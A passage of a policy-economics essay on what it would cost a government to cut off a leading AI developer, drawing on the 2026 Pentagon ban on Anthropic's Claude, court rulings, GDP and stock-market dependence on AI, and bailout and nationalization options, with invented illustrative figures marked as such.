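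Anthropic had reasons to settle quickly. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) suggested that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale. Anthropic's high value therefore made it easier to pressure, at least for a government that didn't own the shares. The government also acted because the models were so capable. Both facts count against the simplest version of the claim that leverage shrinks as a project grows more capable. But the government risked little, because the product it restricted was three days old and had substitutes. The government may also have kept using the models itself. Officials and executives told the Financial Times that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models during the ban, despite Hegseth's earlier order to remove Claude.

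### Losing a leader with no close substitute

Cutting off Anthropic's computing would hurt customers much more than this ban did. In June, Anthropic still had its data centres and could serve displaced users with Opus 4.8. After a computing cutoff, customers would lose every Claude model, including the older ones they fell back on in June, so many would have to pay the full cost of moving to another developer. They would all be moving at once, and OpenAI and Google would need enough spare chips to serve them as well as their existing customers. Even if the suppliers passed Anthropic's chips to those companies, the transfer would take time.

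Customers would lose more if one project pulled well ahead of the rest. In the table above, cutting the substitute's share from 90% to 30% raises the customer's loss over a year more than fivefold, even though the model's value stays the same. But if several developers offer models of similar quality, the leading model can become very valuable without customers losing much more when it is withdrawn. The loss depends on both *V* and *a*, and the June ban mostly tested a case in which *a* was high.

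Customers can also prepare for a withdrawal. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using at least two independent suppliers, keeping an open-weight model as a fallback, and regularly testing the switch. These precautions cost money even if nothing goes wrong, but they lower *K* and raise *a*. The June ban gave customers a reason to take them, so they might lose less in a later withdrawal.

### Allies that depend on American models

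The order angered several allied governments. At the G7 summit in France days later, President Emmanuel Macron said his government wouldn't buy models that somebody could switch off overnight. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, warned in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that cutting off access to foreign services was becoming normal. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while testing their safety, so the order interrupted some of the work that might have shown how dangerous they were.

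These governments have few good alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, call every country except the United States and China a "dependent state". Those two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all 50 of the top-ranked models. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries can't realistically train frontier models. These countries can afford to run open-weight models in their own data centres, which would cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

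How much that would help depends on how good the open-weight models are. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, is a capable general-purpose model but still lags behind the best closed models at hacking. When British and American government testers gave it 41 recent vulnerabilities in a piece of browser software, it never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so with about 20 of them. A country relying on Kimi K3 could do much routine cyber defence but might struggle against attackers with better models. Moonshot also recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, which most countries have to import.

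Some people think dependence matters less than this suggests because the controls won't last. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that US export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that controls may eventually fail, as American restrictions on encryption did in the 1990s, but argue that a country shut out for months or years would still suffer in the meantime. They are probably right about cyber defence, where a few months' delay can matter a great deal.

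In the longer term, Washington risks losing its customers. When the United States kept the power to deny other countries its GPS satellite signal, Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The think tank CEPA contends that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic AI suppliers. Anthropic's third-quarter sales show no sign of a mass departure yet, but governments take years to change suppliers and build data centres.

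### Why foreign customers carry little weight

Foreign customers can't vote in American elections, and most of what they lose falls outside the American economy. Their loss puts pressure on Washington mainly through the sales that American companies give up. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that foreign revenue gives those companies a strong reason to keep serving the rest of the world, but that the June order overrode it. Even Britain, a close ally, couldn't get an exemption. Allied governments could retaliate, for instance by restricting ASML's machines, but that would hurt their own industries and threaten the supply of the models they want.

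Foreign users had some protection in June because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from Americans. The order didn't target most American customers, but they lost the models too, and they had standing to sue and contacts in Washington to complain to.

Suppose a similar ban cost American customers $1 billion and foreign customers $3 billion (these numbers are also invented). If the government gave foreign losses a tenth of the weight of American ones, it would count a loss of $1.3 billion. If Anthropic could check nationality reliably and block only foreigners, the government would count only $0.3 billion. With its other costs unchanged and small, its break-even probability would fall by about three-quarters, even though foreign customers would lose just as much. Better identity checks would therefore make a ban on foreign users easier to impose, but they wouldn't reduce the losses from an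 input cutoff, because a project that loses its computing can't serve Americans either.

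## Military reliance on a single AI developer

A host government gives much more weight to its own armed forces than to foreign customers. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model on the US military's classified networks. President Trump ordered the military to give up Claude the day before it began striking Iran. The removal took a little over seven months.

### How a model gets onto classified networks

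A developer first has to pass security vetting, which is slow. Anthropic's took 18 months before the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they had special versions called Claude Gov.

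Military users reached these models through other companies' software. The best known is the Maven Smart System, an intelligence platform run by the data company Palantir. Anthropic handed over a finished model and then had no way to see the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. To improve it, Anthropic had to train a new model, and the cloud companies and the Pentagon tested that model before anyone could use it.

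A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Changing the work built around the model takes much longer. Technicians have to disconnect each system that uses it, and the replacement needs its own security approvals. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. Users also have to learn the new model's faults.

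Still, the military could have relied on Claude much more heavily than it did. Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot than an independent agent, with no connection to weapons. It summarised information that analysts could, in principle, have read themselves.

### From a contract dispute to a removal order

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that it was pressing four leading developers to accept similar terms. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare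 and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

Pentagon officials replied that law and policy already restricted both, and that they couldn't argue over individual cases with a private company. They also worried about Anthropic's intentions after one of its executives asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

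Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the military and some other agencies six months to phase them out.

The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The military, however, kept using Claude. The CBS News article *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* cites two people familiar with the matter who said the military had used Claude in the Iran strikes, though it is unclear how. The phase-out allowed continued use, so the report doesn't prove that commanders needed the model.

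The Pentagon also seems to have wanted a deal even while punishing the company. Michael was on the phone offering one when Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here". The email is further evidence that the Pentagon meant the threat to win a concession.

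The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered military organisations to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by about the start of September, but allowed exemptions for critical missions. Some contractors moved faster than the order required. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reported that ten companies backed by the investor J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work within days and were replacing it.

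Those companies may have given up more than they had to. Government lawyers later told the California court that under the designation, contractors could use Claude even to write software for national security systems, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A vague threat from a large customer can make other companies break with a project before any rule requires it.

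### How the removal went

In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, after the deadline had passed, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

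The BBC's sources disagreed and said Claude was still in Maven in late September. Both accounts could be partly right if the main Maven service had moved and some installations hadn't. Michael also had an obvious reason to make the change sound easy. In early October, about five weeks after the deadline, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a BBC story published in Spanish by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Korean news site iNews24 attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

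It's unclear how much quality the military lost. Michael said Maven's users much preferred the newer OpenAI models to Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. But another official told Vincent that Claude took 20 minutes at home to do what took four hours on government systems. That official blamed the government platform, which couldn't run agents or connect to an inbox, so this comparison isn't a fair test of the models either.

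The administration wanted to punish Anthropic but also wanted its best model, and other parts of the government kept working with the company throughout. According to April news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's model for cyber defence. In September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

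### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled mostly for the company. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair hearing and had misused a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The court reasoned that officials who feared sabotage wouldn't have threatened to compel Anthropic's services days earlier or kept negotiating afterwards. It also said the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor.

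On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in case No. 26-1049, applying a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply-chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever their motives. Anthropic had no switch for turning Claude off, but it shaped how each new version behaved, and the majority thought the military couldn't use old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered only deceptive or subversive acts, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to obey the Pentagon or risk the same label.

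The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower law, so the decisions don't directly conflict. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

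The war made Claude more useful to the military but made judges less willing to protect Anthropic. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave more weight to the military's control of its technology during a conflict than to one company's financial losses. Anthropic told the court that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

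### Why reliance delayed the break

The Pentagon could afford to break with Anthropic because other developers could do most of the work, and because it could keep using Claude until they were ready. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude was worth $10 million a week to the military and that moving to another model took 31 weeks, about as long as the real removal. Leaving aside the one-off cost of switching, the military would lose these amounts over two years:

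| | Substitute replaces 90% | Substitute replaces 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude stays in use during the move | $73 million | $511 million |
| Claude stops at once | $383 million | $821 million |

Keeping Claude during the move to a substitute saves the military $310 million, whether the substitute is good or poor. That is most of the loss if the substitute is good, but with a poor one the military would still lose $7 million every week after the move. A longer phase-out would only postpone those weekly losses unless rival models improved in the meantime.

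The phase-out also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Trump threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic didn't cooperate. If the government cut off a developer's chips or power, the developer might be less willing to help, or unable to.

An input cutoff, however, wouldn't immediately take a model away from the military. Claude ran on classified networks that Anthropic didn't control, so the installed model could have kept working even if Anthropic had lost all its computing. The military would have needed to keep the computers that ran its installed copies, and it would have gone without new versions. Missing new versions matters more the longer a cutoff lasts and the faster rival armies get better models. A government that planned for this could spare its armed forces much of the early disruption from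 a cutoff, though civilian customers would still lose service.

### If only one developer had been good enough

Hegseth's remark about other vendors turned out to be true, though he made it partly to bargain. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. xAI had recently signed one too, although Axios' sources doubted that Grok could fully replace Claude. Google was in talks to move its Gemini models from unclassified systems to classified ones.

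If none of these models had been good enough, the Pentagon's main choices would have been to accept Anthropic's restrictions, manage with a worse tool, or try to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth had threatened. Accepting the restrictions would have made little practical difference if the military had no plans for either banned use. Officials had told CBS News that both uses were already unlawful or restricted. But they also objected on principle to a supplier limiting what the military could do, and relying on a sole supplier would have strengthened that objection.

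A government that can't replace an AI project may be less willing to cut it off but more willing to take control of it, so being irreplaceable doesn't necessarily give the project much freedom. A court order might get the military an existing model, but it would be much harder to make unwilling researchers build a good new one, and they could resign.

The Pentagon may not have gained much on the disputed terms by switching. Axios reported that OpenAI had similar limits, and Scientific American reported that OpenAI added protections against surveillance after a public backlash. This fits the California court's view that officials were punishing Anthropic for its criticism. The episode is also limited evidence about dangerous AI, because the government gave up a tool over the developer's wish for more safeguards than the government wanted. It might be more or less willing to accept the same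 loss to stop a project it feared.

Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whichever model it was, and now wanted several. If it gets them, breaking with any one developer later should be quicker and cheaper.

### The SpaceX contracts

SpaceX is a useful comparison because the government had fewer alternatives. In June 2025 Trump fell out with Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, and suggested cancelling his companies' government contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the capsule that carried NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station, but he withdrew the threat within hours. The following month, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were vital to the Defense Department and NASA.

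Replacing SpaceX would have taken years. Boeing's competing capsule, Starliner, had returned from its first crewed test flight in 2024 without its crew because of technical problems. To take over a launch schedule, another company has to build rockets and show that they work, not just sign a contract and pass a security review.

The review probably helped SpaceX keep its contracts, but Trump might have left them alone anyway because the quarrel cooled. He also ordered agencies to drop Anthropic before anyone had finished working out how to replace it, which suggests that governments don't always calculate the cost first. The comparison still supports the idea that substitutes matter more than importance, because Claude and SpaceX were both important to the military, but it could replace only Claude within a year.

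The government's response to its dependence on Claude may also have increased its dependence on SpaceX. SpaceX owns xAI, which makes Grok, so every military task that moves from Claude to Grok gives the government another reason to stay on good terms with Musk.

### Whether a cutoff would help a rival state

A government may also hesitate to stop its leading project because a rival state could catch up. In the United States, people usually have China in mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that America needed to keep a healthy lead in AI for its security. Whether a cutoff would lose that lead depends on how large the lead is, how long the cutoff lasts, and how far the next American project is behind the leading one.

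Suppose the country's leading project is ℓ months ahead of the rival state and *d* months ahead of the next domestic project. The government stops the leader for *P* months. The country's best model then stays at the same level until the next project catches up or the leader resumes, whichever comes first. If the rival closes the gap by *s* months for each month of this standstill, the lead afterwards is

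$$\text{new lead} = \ell - s \times \min(P, d)$$

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The examples below use that figure, and their other numbers are invented.

| Projects stopped | Length of stop | Gap to next domestic project | Rival's gain per month | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader only | 12 months | 3 months | 1 month | 4 months ahead |
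| Leader only | 12 months | 10 months | 1 month | 3 months behind |
| All domestic projects | 3 months | – | 1 month | 4 months ahead |
| All domestic projects | 12 months | – | 1 month | 5 months behind |
| All domestic projects | 12 months | – | half a month | 1 month ahead |

If the leader has a close domestic competitor, stopping the leader for a year shortens the country's lead by only three months. The loss might be smaller still if the competitor got the leader's chips and sped up. The argument about a rival state is much stronger against stopping every domestic project, or a single project that is far ahead of the others. The military would also find the leader's model hardest to replace in that second case.

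The last row covers the possibility that the rival depends on the leader. Developers can copy published methods and train their own models on a better model's answers (distillation). Stopping the American leaders would slow Chinese developers too if they make much of their progress this way, but not if they make most of it through their own research. The lead also varies by task, which an average doesn't show. Kimi K3's weakness at hacking, for example, suggests that the United States might be able to stop for longer in cyber operations without falling behind.

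A lead can also be a reason to accept a pause. Aschenbrenner himself argued that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to make AI safe. A government that refuses to give up even one month of a seven-month lead gets no safety benefit from it. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that a country close to a decisive advantage should expect its rivals to threaten to sabotage its AI projects, so a very large lead might also be dangerous.

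In the decision rule, the rival can raise a government's break-even probability in two ways. Losing part of the lead adds to the cost of a cutoff, *C*. If the rival then builds the same dangerous system, the cutoff removes less of the risk, which lowers *e*. Suppose the harm would cost $10 trillion, and a year-long cutoff would cost $100 billion and remove half the risk. The break-even probability is then 2%. Valuing the lost lead at another $400 billion raises it to 10%. If the rival's progress also cuts *e* from 0.5 to 0.1, the break-even probability rises to 50%.

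As with resold chips, the effect on *e* depends on what the government fears. If it fears that a project's leaders will seize power at home, the effect is small, and the cost of the lost lead is the main objection to acting. If it fears AI that nobody can control, the effect may be large. In that case, however, reaching that level of capability first would be no advantage, so the government shouldn't also count the full $400 billion as a loss. If it leaves out the $400 billion and *e* is still 0.1, the break-even probability is 10%.

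## Tax revenue, growth and the expectation of a government rescue

A host government also collects taxes from its AI companies, and voters may credit or blame it for the AI boom's effect on the economy. Most of this tax revenue comes from the industry as a whole, so it protects a single project from a cutoff much less than all the leading projects together.

### Where the tax comes from

The federal government taxes company profits at 21%. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so it probably owes little, but its suppliers owe a lot. If Nvidia's tax bill was 15% of its profit, it owed about $11 billion for the October quarter, though some of that goes to other governments. If Nvidia lost one developer as a customer and sold the chips to another, the federal government would collect about the same amount.

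A building boom also delays tax payments. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they start using it. A profitable cloud company that buys $10 billion of servers therefore pays $2.1 billion less in federal tax that year and more in later years. If a cutoff stopped those purchases, tax receipts might rise for a while before the lost profits reduced them.

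AI researchers are well paid, often in shares, and owe income and payroll tax on that pay. Other shareholders owe capital gains tax only when they sell, and pension funds and charities mostly don't owe it at all. Suppose a cutoff halved Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value, and taxable American investors would eventually have sold shares and realized a third of the lost $750 billion as gains, taxed at the top federal rate of 23.8%. The government would lose about $60 billion in tax, but over many years, and it isn't yet relying on most of that money.

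Local governments tax data centres as property. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, gets a large part of its revenue this way. That revenue depends on companies keeping the buildings full of equipment, and it makes little difference which AI developer uses them. Many states waive sales tax on the equipment to attract data centres.

Owning shares would tie the government more closely to particular projects. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in 2025, and it takes a share of revenue from some chip exports to China. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that in June 2026 President Trump was interested in public stakes in the leading AI developers. A 10% stake in Anthropic would expose the government to the same $75 billion loss as the cloud company in the earlier example.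 For a government that feared a $10 trillion harm and could halve the risk with a cutoff, this would add 1.5 percentage points to the break-even probability. That is a small increase, but the officials who had bought the shares would have to explain the loss. Voting shares might also let officials change the project's plans without a cutoff.

### How much growth comes from AI

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so imports are subtracted from total spending. If an American company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $7 billion on foreign equipment, investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $7 billion, and GDP rises by only $3 billion. An estimate that counts the whole $10 billion greatly overstates how much the economy depends on AI.

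*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), estimates AI's contribution to US growth by adding up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracting net imports of computers and parts. By this method, AI contributed 0.73 percentage points, or about a third, of the 2.1% annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Without subtracting imports, the contribution would have been 1.18 points, more than half. In the last quarter of 2025, subtracting imports reduced it from 0.75 points to 0.14.

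Knightley (2026) reached a similar result in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* for the year to the second quarter of 2026. His broadest measure, which includes even medical instruments and photocopiers, accounted for 50% of growth. The share fell to 36% when he counted only computers, software and data centres and subtracted imports. Both methods include some ordinary office computers and software, so the true share is probably a little lower.

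The boost may have been smaller in the third quarter. The economy grew at a 3.4% annual rate and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). But *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) found that computer and software investment added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. That comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs American workers.

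Other estimates are much more extreme. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025, while Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs said AI investment contributed "basically zero" over the whole year, according to Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year*. Much of the gap arises because Furman's figure doesn't subtract imports. The most reasonable estimate for the first half of 2026 is about a third of growth.

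Because of these imports, foreign suppliers would bear much of the initial loss from a cutoff. If the company above cancelled its data centre, American production would fall by about $3 billion, and factories in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere would lose most of the other $7 billion. (Some of that money would have come back to the United States, because the price of an imported server includes Nvidia's profit.) The host government's potential loss is therefore smaller than the headline investment figures.

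Other industries would also replace some of the lost activity. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that AI is taking construction workers away from other projects and may have pushed up interest rates. Investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and housing construction has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. If the AI boom stopped, builders could eventually go back to houses and offices. The economy might therefore be very vulnerable to a cutoff in the first few months but less so over several years.

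### One project's shares and everyone's

The stock market depends on AI more heavily than GDP does. In *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, Bianco (2026) counted 41 AI-related companies that made up 48.7% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. The list includes eight utilities and four makers of heavy equipment, and it counts each company's whole value, so the total includes Amazon's retail business. Bloomberg reviewed more than 70 pension funds and found that they had about 44% of their share investments in technology, worth $610 billion, according to 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026).

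Rising shares lead people to spend more. Knightley assumes that households spend about 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth. The figure is low because the richest fifth of households by income hold 72% of the wealth and spend little of what they gain. It gives a rough idea of how much consumer spending would fall if AI shares lost half their value. (Nvidia is worth more than $5 trillion and makes up about 8% of the S&P 500, so the estimate puts the whole index at about $62 trillion.)

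| Shares that lose half their value | Wealth lost | Fall in spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | $0.75 trillion | $11 billion | 0.03% |
| All 41 AI-related companies | $15 trillion | $230 billion | 0.7% |

Both estimates are too high in one respect, because foreigners own some of the shares. Still, the second loss is about 20 times the first. A government could barely detect the effect of one developer's share price on consumer spending, but a fall in share prices across the whole industry might help cause a recession.

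The two cases are harder to separate if investors take one cutoff as a sign of more to come. Shares rose the day after the November 2026 midterm elections, then fell sharply the next day, though nobody had yet cut anything off. The Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, dropped more than 5%. *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (Nam, 2026) attributed the fall to fears that a Democratic Congress and the states would crack down on AI and data centres. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) put the loss at $3 trillion.

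A government that stopped one project would therefore want to convince investors that it would not stop the others too. This would be fairly easy if the government objected to something particular to that project, such as its leaders' plans to seize power, but hard if it objected to a level of capability that the others were about to reach.

### Why a government may not keep its word

If a large AI developer ran out of money, the government might rescue it with loans, guarantees or contracts. The government has good reason to rule this out in advance, because a company that expects a rescue can take bigger risks. But it may decide to rescue the company anyway when the company is about to fail.

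Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained this problem, called time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). It arises when the plan that was best beforehand is no longer best once people have acted. In one of their examples, the government doesn't want houses built on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. People build there anyway because they expect the government to protect the houses once they are standing.

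Suppose the failure of an AI developer would cost the economy $100 billion and a rescue would cost $40 billion. If the company believes that nobody will save it, it borrows cautiously and has a 5% chance of failing. If it expects a rescue, it borrows more and the chance is 20%. (All these numbers are invented.)

- If the company believes there will be no rescue, the expected cost is 5% × $100 billion = $5 billion.
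- If the company expects a rescue and gets it, the expected cost is 20% × $40 billion = $8 billion.

The government would like the company to believe it will get no help. But once the company is failing, the government must choose between losing $100 billion and paying $40 billion to rescue it. Lenders can work this out, so they may keep lending despite the government's announcement that it won't help.

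The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed how the expectation of a rescue affected state-owned firms under socialism. When a firm lost money, the state usually covered the loss with subsidies, tax relief or easy credit, a situation he called a soft budget constraint. Managers therefore worried less about costs and kept asking for more materials and investment. An AI developer that expected similar help might sign larger computing contracts than it could afford, which would raise the cost of letting it fail.

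Governments sometimes let large firms fail. The United States allowed the investment bank Lehman Brothers to go bankrupt in September 2008 and rescued the insurer AIG a day later. Lenders had to guess which firms the government would save.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies the problem to frontier AI. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that developers can expect help after a disaster only if it is large enough to make the government respond and the government sees the industry as critical to the economy or national security. He thinks the first condition holds until someone rules out the worst risks, and that the second is becoming more likely. Even without a bailout, a developer would escape some of the cost if the government paid to contain an accident or support its victims.

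A threat to cut off a dangerous project can be time-inconsistent in the same way. A government might announce that it will stop any project that fails a safety test, but then prefer to give a very valuable one another chance when it fails. A developer that expects this has a reason to make its project valuable quickly and less reason to prepare for the test.

### OpenAI's backstop remark

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal "backstop" in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. In a backstop, the government promises to cover some losses if a borrower can't pay. The dispute ended within days, after David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no bailout and OpenAI's Sam Altman disowned the idea.

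Sacks argued that if one American AI developer failed, others would take its place. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, agrees that the country needs AI more than it needs OpenAI, but doubts that the two are so easy to separate. OpenAI had signed so many deals with other companies that its failure might bring some of them down too.

Leicht thinks OpenAI gained more from seeming too big to fail than it would have from an actual bailout. Investors and foreign governments could feel safer making deals with it, and politicians might hesitate to withdraw their support. But this benefit lasted only while nobody openly mentioned the possibility of a rescue. After Friar's remark, critics treated even unrelated OpenAI proposals, such as tax credits for the AI supply chain, as attempts to get a bailout. The White House had also publicly committed itself against a rescue, so a later one would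 be more embarrassing.

He doubts that the government would have rescued OpenAI anyway. It saved American carmakers in 2008–09 because they employed many people in a politically important state, and the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 because the military needed it. OpenAI had few employees, mostly in California, and its collapse might have made people doubt that its technology was so important. Other companies could also reuse its computers and hire its staff, whereas a car factory is expensive to convert.

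This argument has weakened somewhat since then. Developers have signed much larger contracts, and the military relies on their models more. But computers are still easier to reuse than car factories, which makes a failure or a cutoff less costly. Leicht's account also suggests that a project can reduce its protection by claiming to be indispensable, because politicians and voters then realize they may have to pay to rescue it.

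### Keeping the services but stopping the project

Lost services, angry lenders and falling share prices may make a government unwilling to let an AI project fail, just as they make it unwilling to shut one down. But shutting a project down may also prevent a disaster, which an ordinary bankruptcy would not. A government can therefore be right to rescue a harmless company and to shut down a dangerous one that is just as valuable.

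The government's ability to carry out a rescue may make a cutoff more likely. If cutting off the developer above would cause the same $100 billion loss and bring an expected safety benefit of $60 billion, the government wouldn't act. But if it could spend $40 billion to pay the lenders and keep the older models running, and this prevented the rest of the loss, the cutoff would be worthwhile. Bank regulators already have some tools for this kind of planned rescue.

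Japan did something similar after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. The government put money into the plant's owner, TEPCO, and took control of it in 2012. Nearly all of Japan's reactors were also shut down, and most stayed shut for years. The government saved the company, but for a time the country gave up most of its nuclear power. However, the reactors closed after a visible disaster. It would be harder to persuade people to accept such a loss to prevent an AI disaster that hadn't happened yet.

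A takeover could also keep an AI developer's services going. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026) proposed that the government buy the two companies if they failed financially, to preserve their work. Research would move to public laboratories, and the data centres would run like water or electricity utilities. Executives and investors would get no generous payout. The idea looks less urgent for Anthropic after its share sale in November, but a government could use the same arrangement to stop a company it feared.

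A government takeover could halt the training of new models while customers and the military kept the existing ones, which would remove part of the risk with fewer services lost than in a cutoff. Replacing the company's leaders might help a great deal if they were the source of the danger, though it would give the same power to whoever ran the government. If the danger came from training more capable AI, a takeover would help only if the new owners stopped that training. They might not, because they would now receive the revenue and the military advantages themselves.

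The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will avoid a direct takeover unless there is a crisis, because a takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution. A gradual "soft nationalization" seems more likely. Officials would first get information about new models, then gain influence over their release, and finally build the models into military and intelligence work. The first two steps would help the government decide when to stop a project, but the third would increase what it loses by stopping one.

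### Voters who don't share the gains

The gains from AI go mostly to people who own shares. According to Knightley, the bottom 60% of American households by income hold only 15% of the country's wealth, and about 2–3% of households pay for AI subscriptions. Baker estimates that total wages rose just 0.6% over the past year after inflation. In figures Knightley cites, companies gave AI as a reason for nearly a quarter of the job cuts they announced, although he thinks its overall effect on jobs is still modest. People living near data centres complain about noise, land use and electricity bills.

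The industry may still be politically strong. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group with a lot at stake often organises better than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. A few rich AI companies can hire lobbyists and fund campaigns more easily than millions of people can organise over a slightly higher power bill, although elections let those people act with little effort.

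The November 2026 midterms partly tested whether the AI industry's economic weight protects it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that the government announced the strong third-quarter growth figures five days before the vote, and that Trump praised them on his way to a rally. His party then lost both houses of Congress. *AI data center backlash fuels votes for change* (CBS News, 2026) reported that worries about AI and data centres had helped drive votes for change.

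Voters were also angry about inflation, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so the overall result doesn't reveal much about AI. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups favouring AI safety did well. The groups' results are better evidence that economic importance and campaign money didn't protect the industry much at the polls, though it can still lobby the people who won. Major restrictions passed by Congress would also need Trump's signature.

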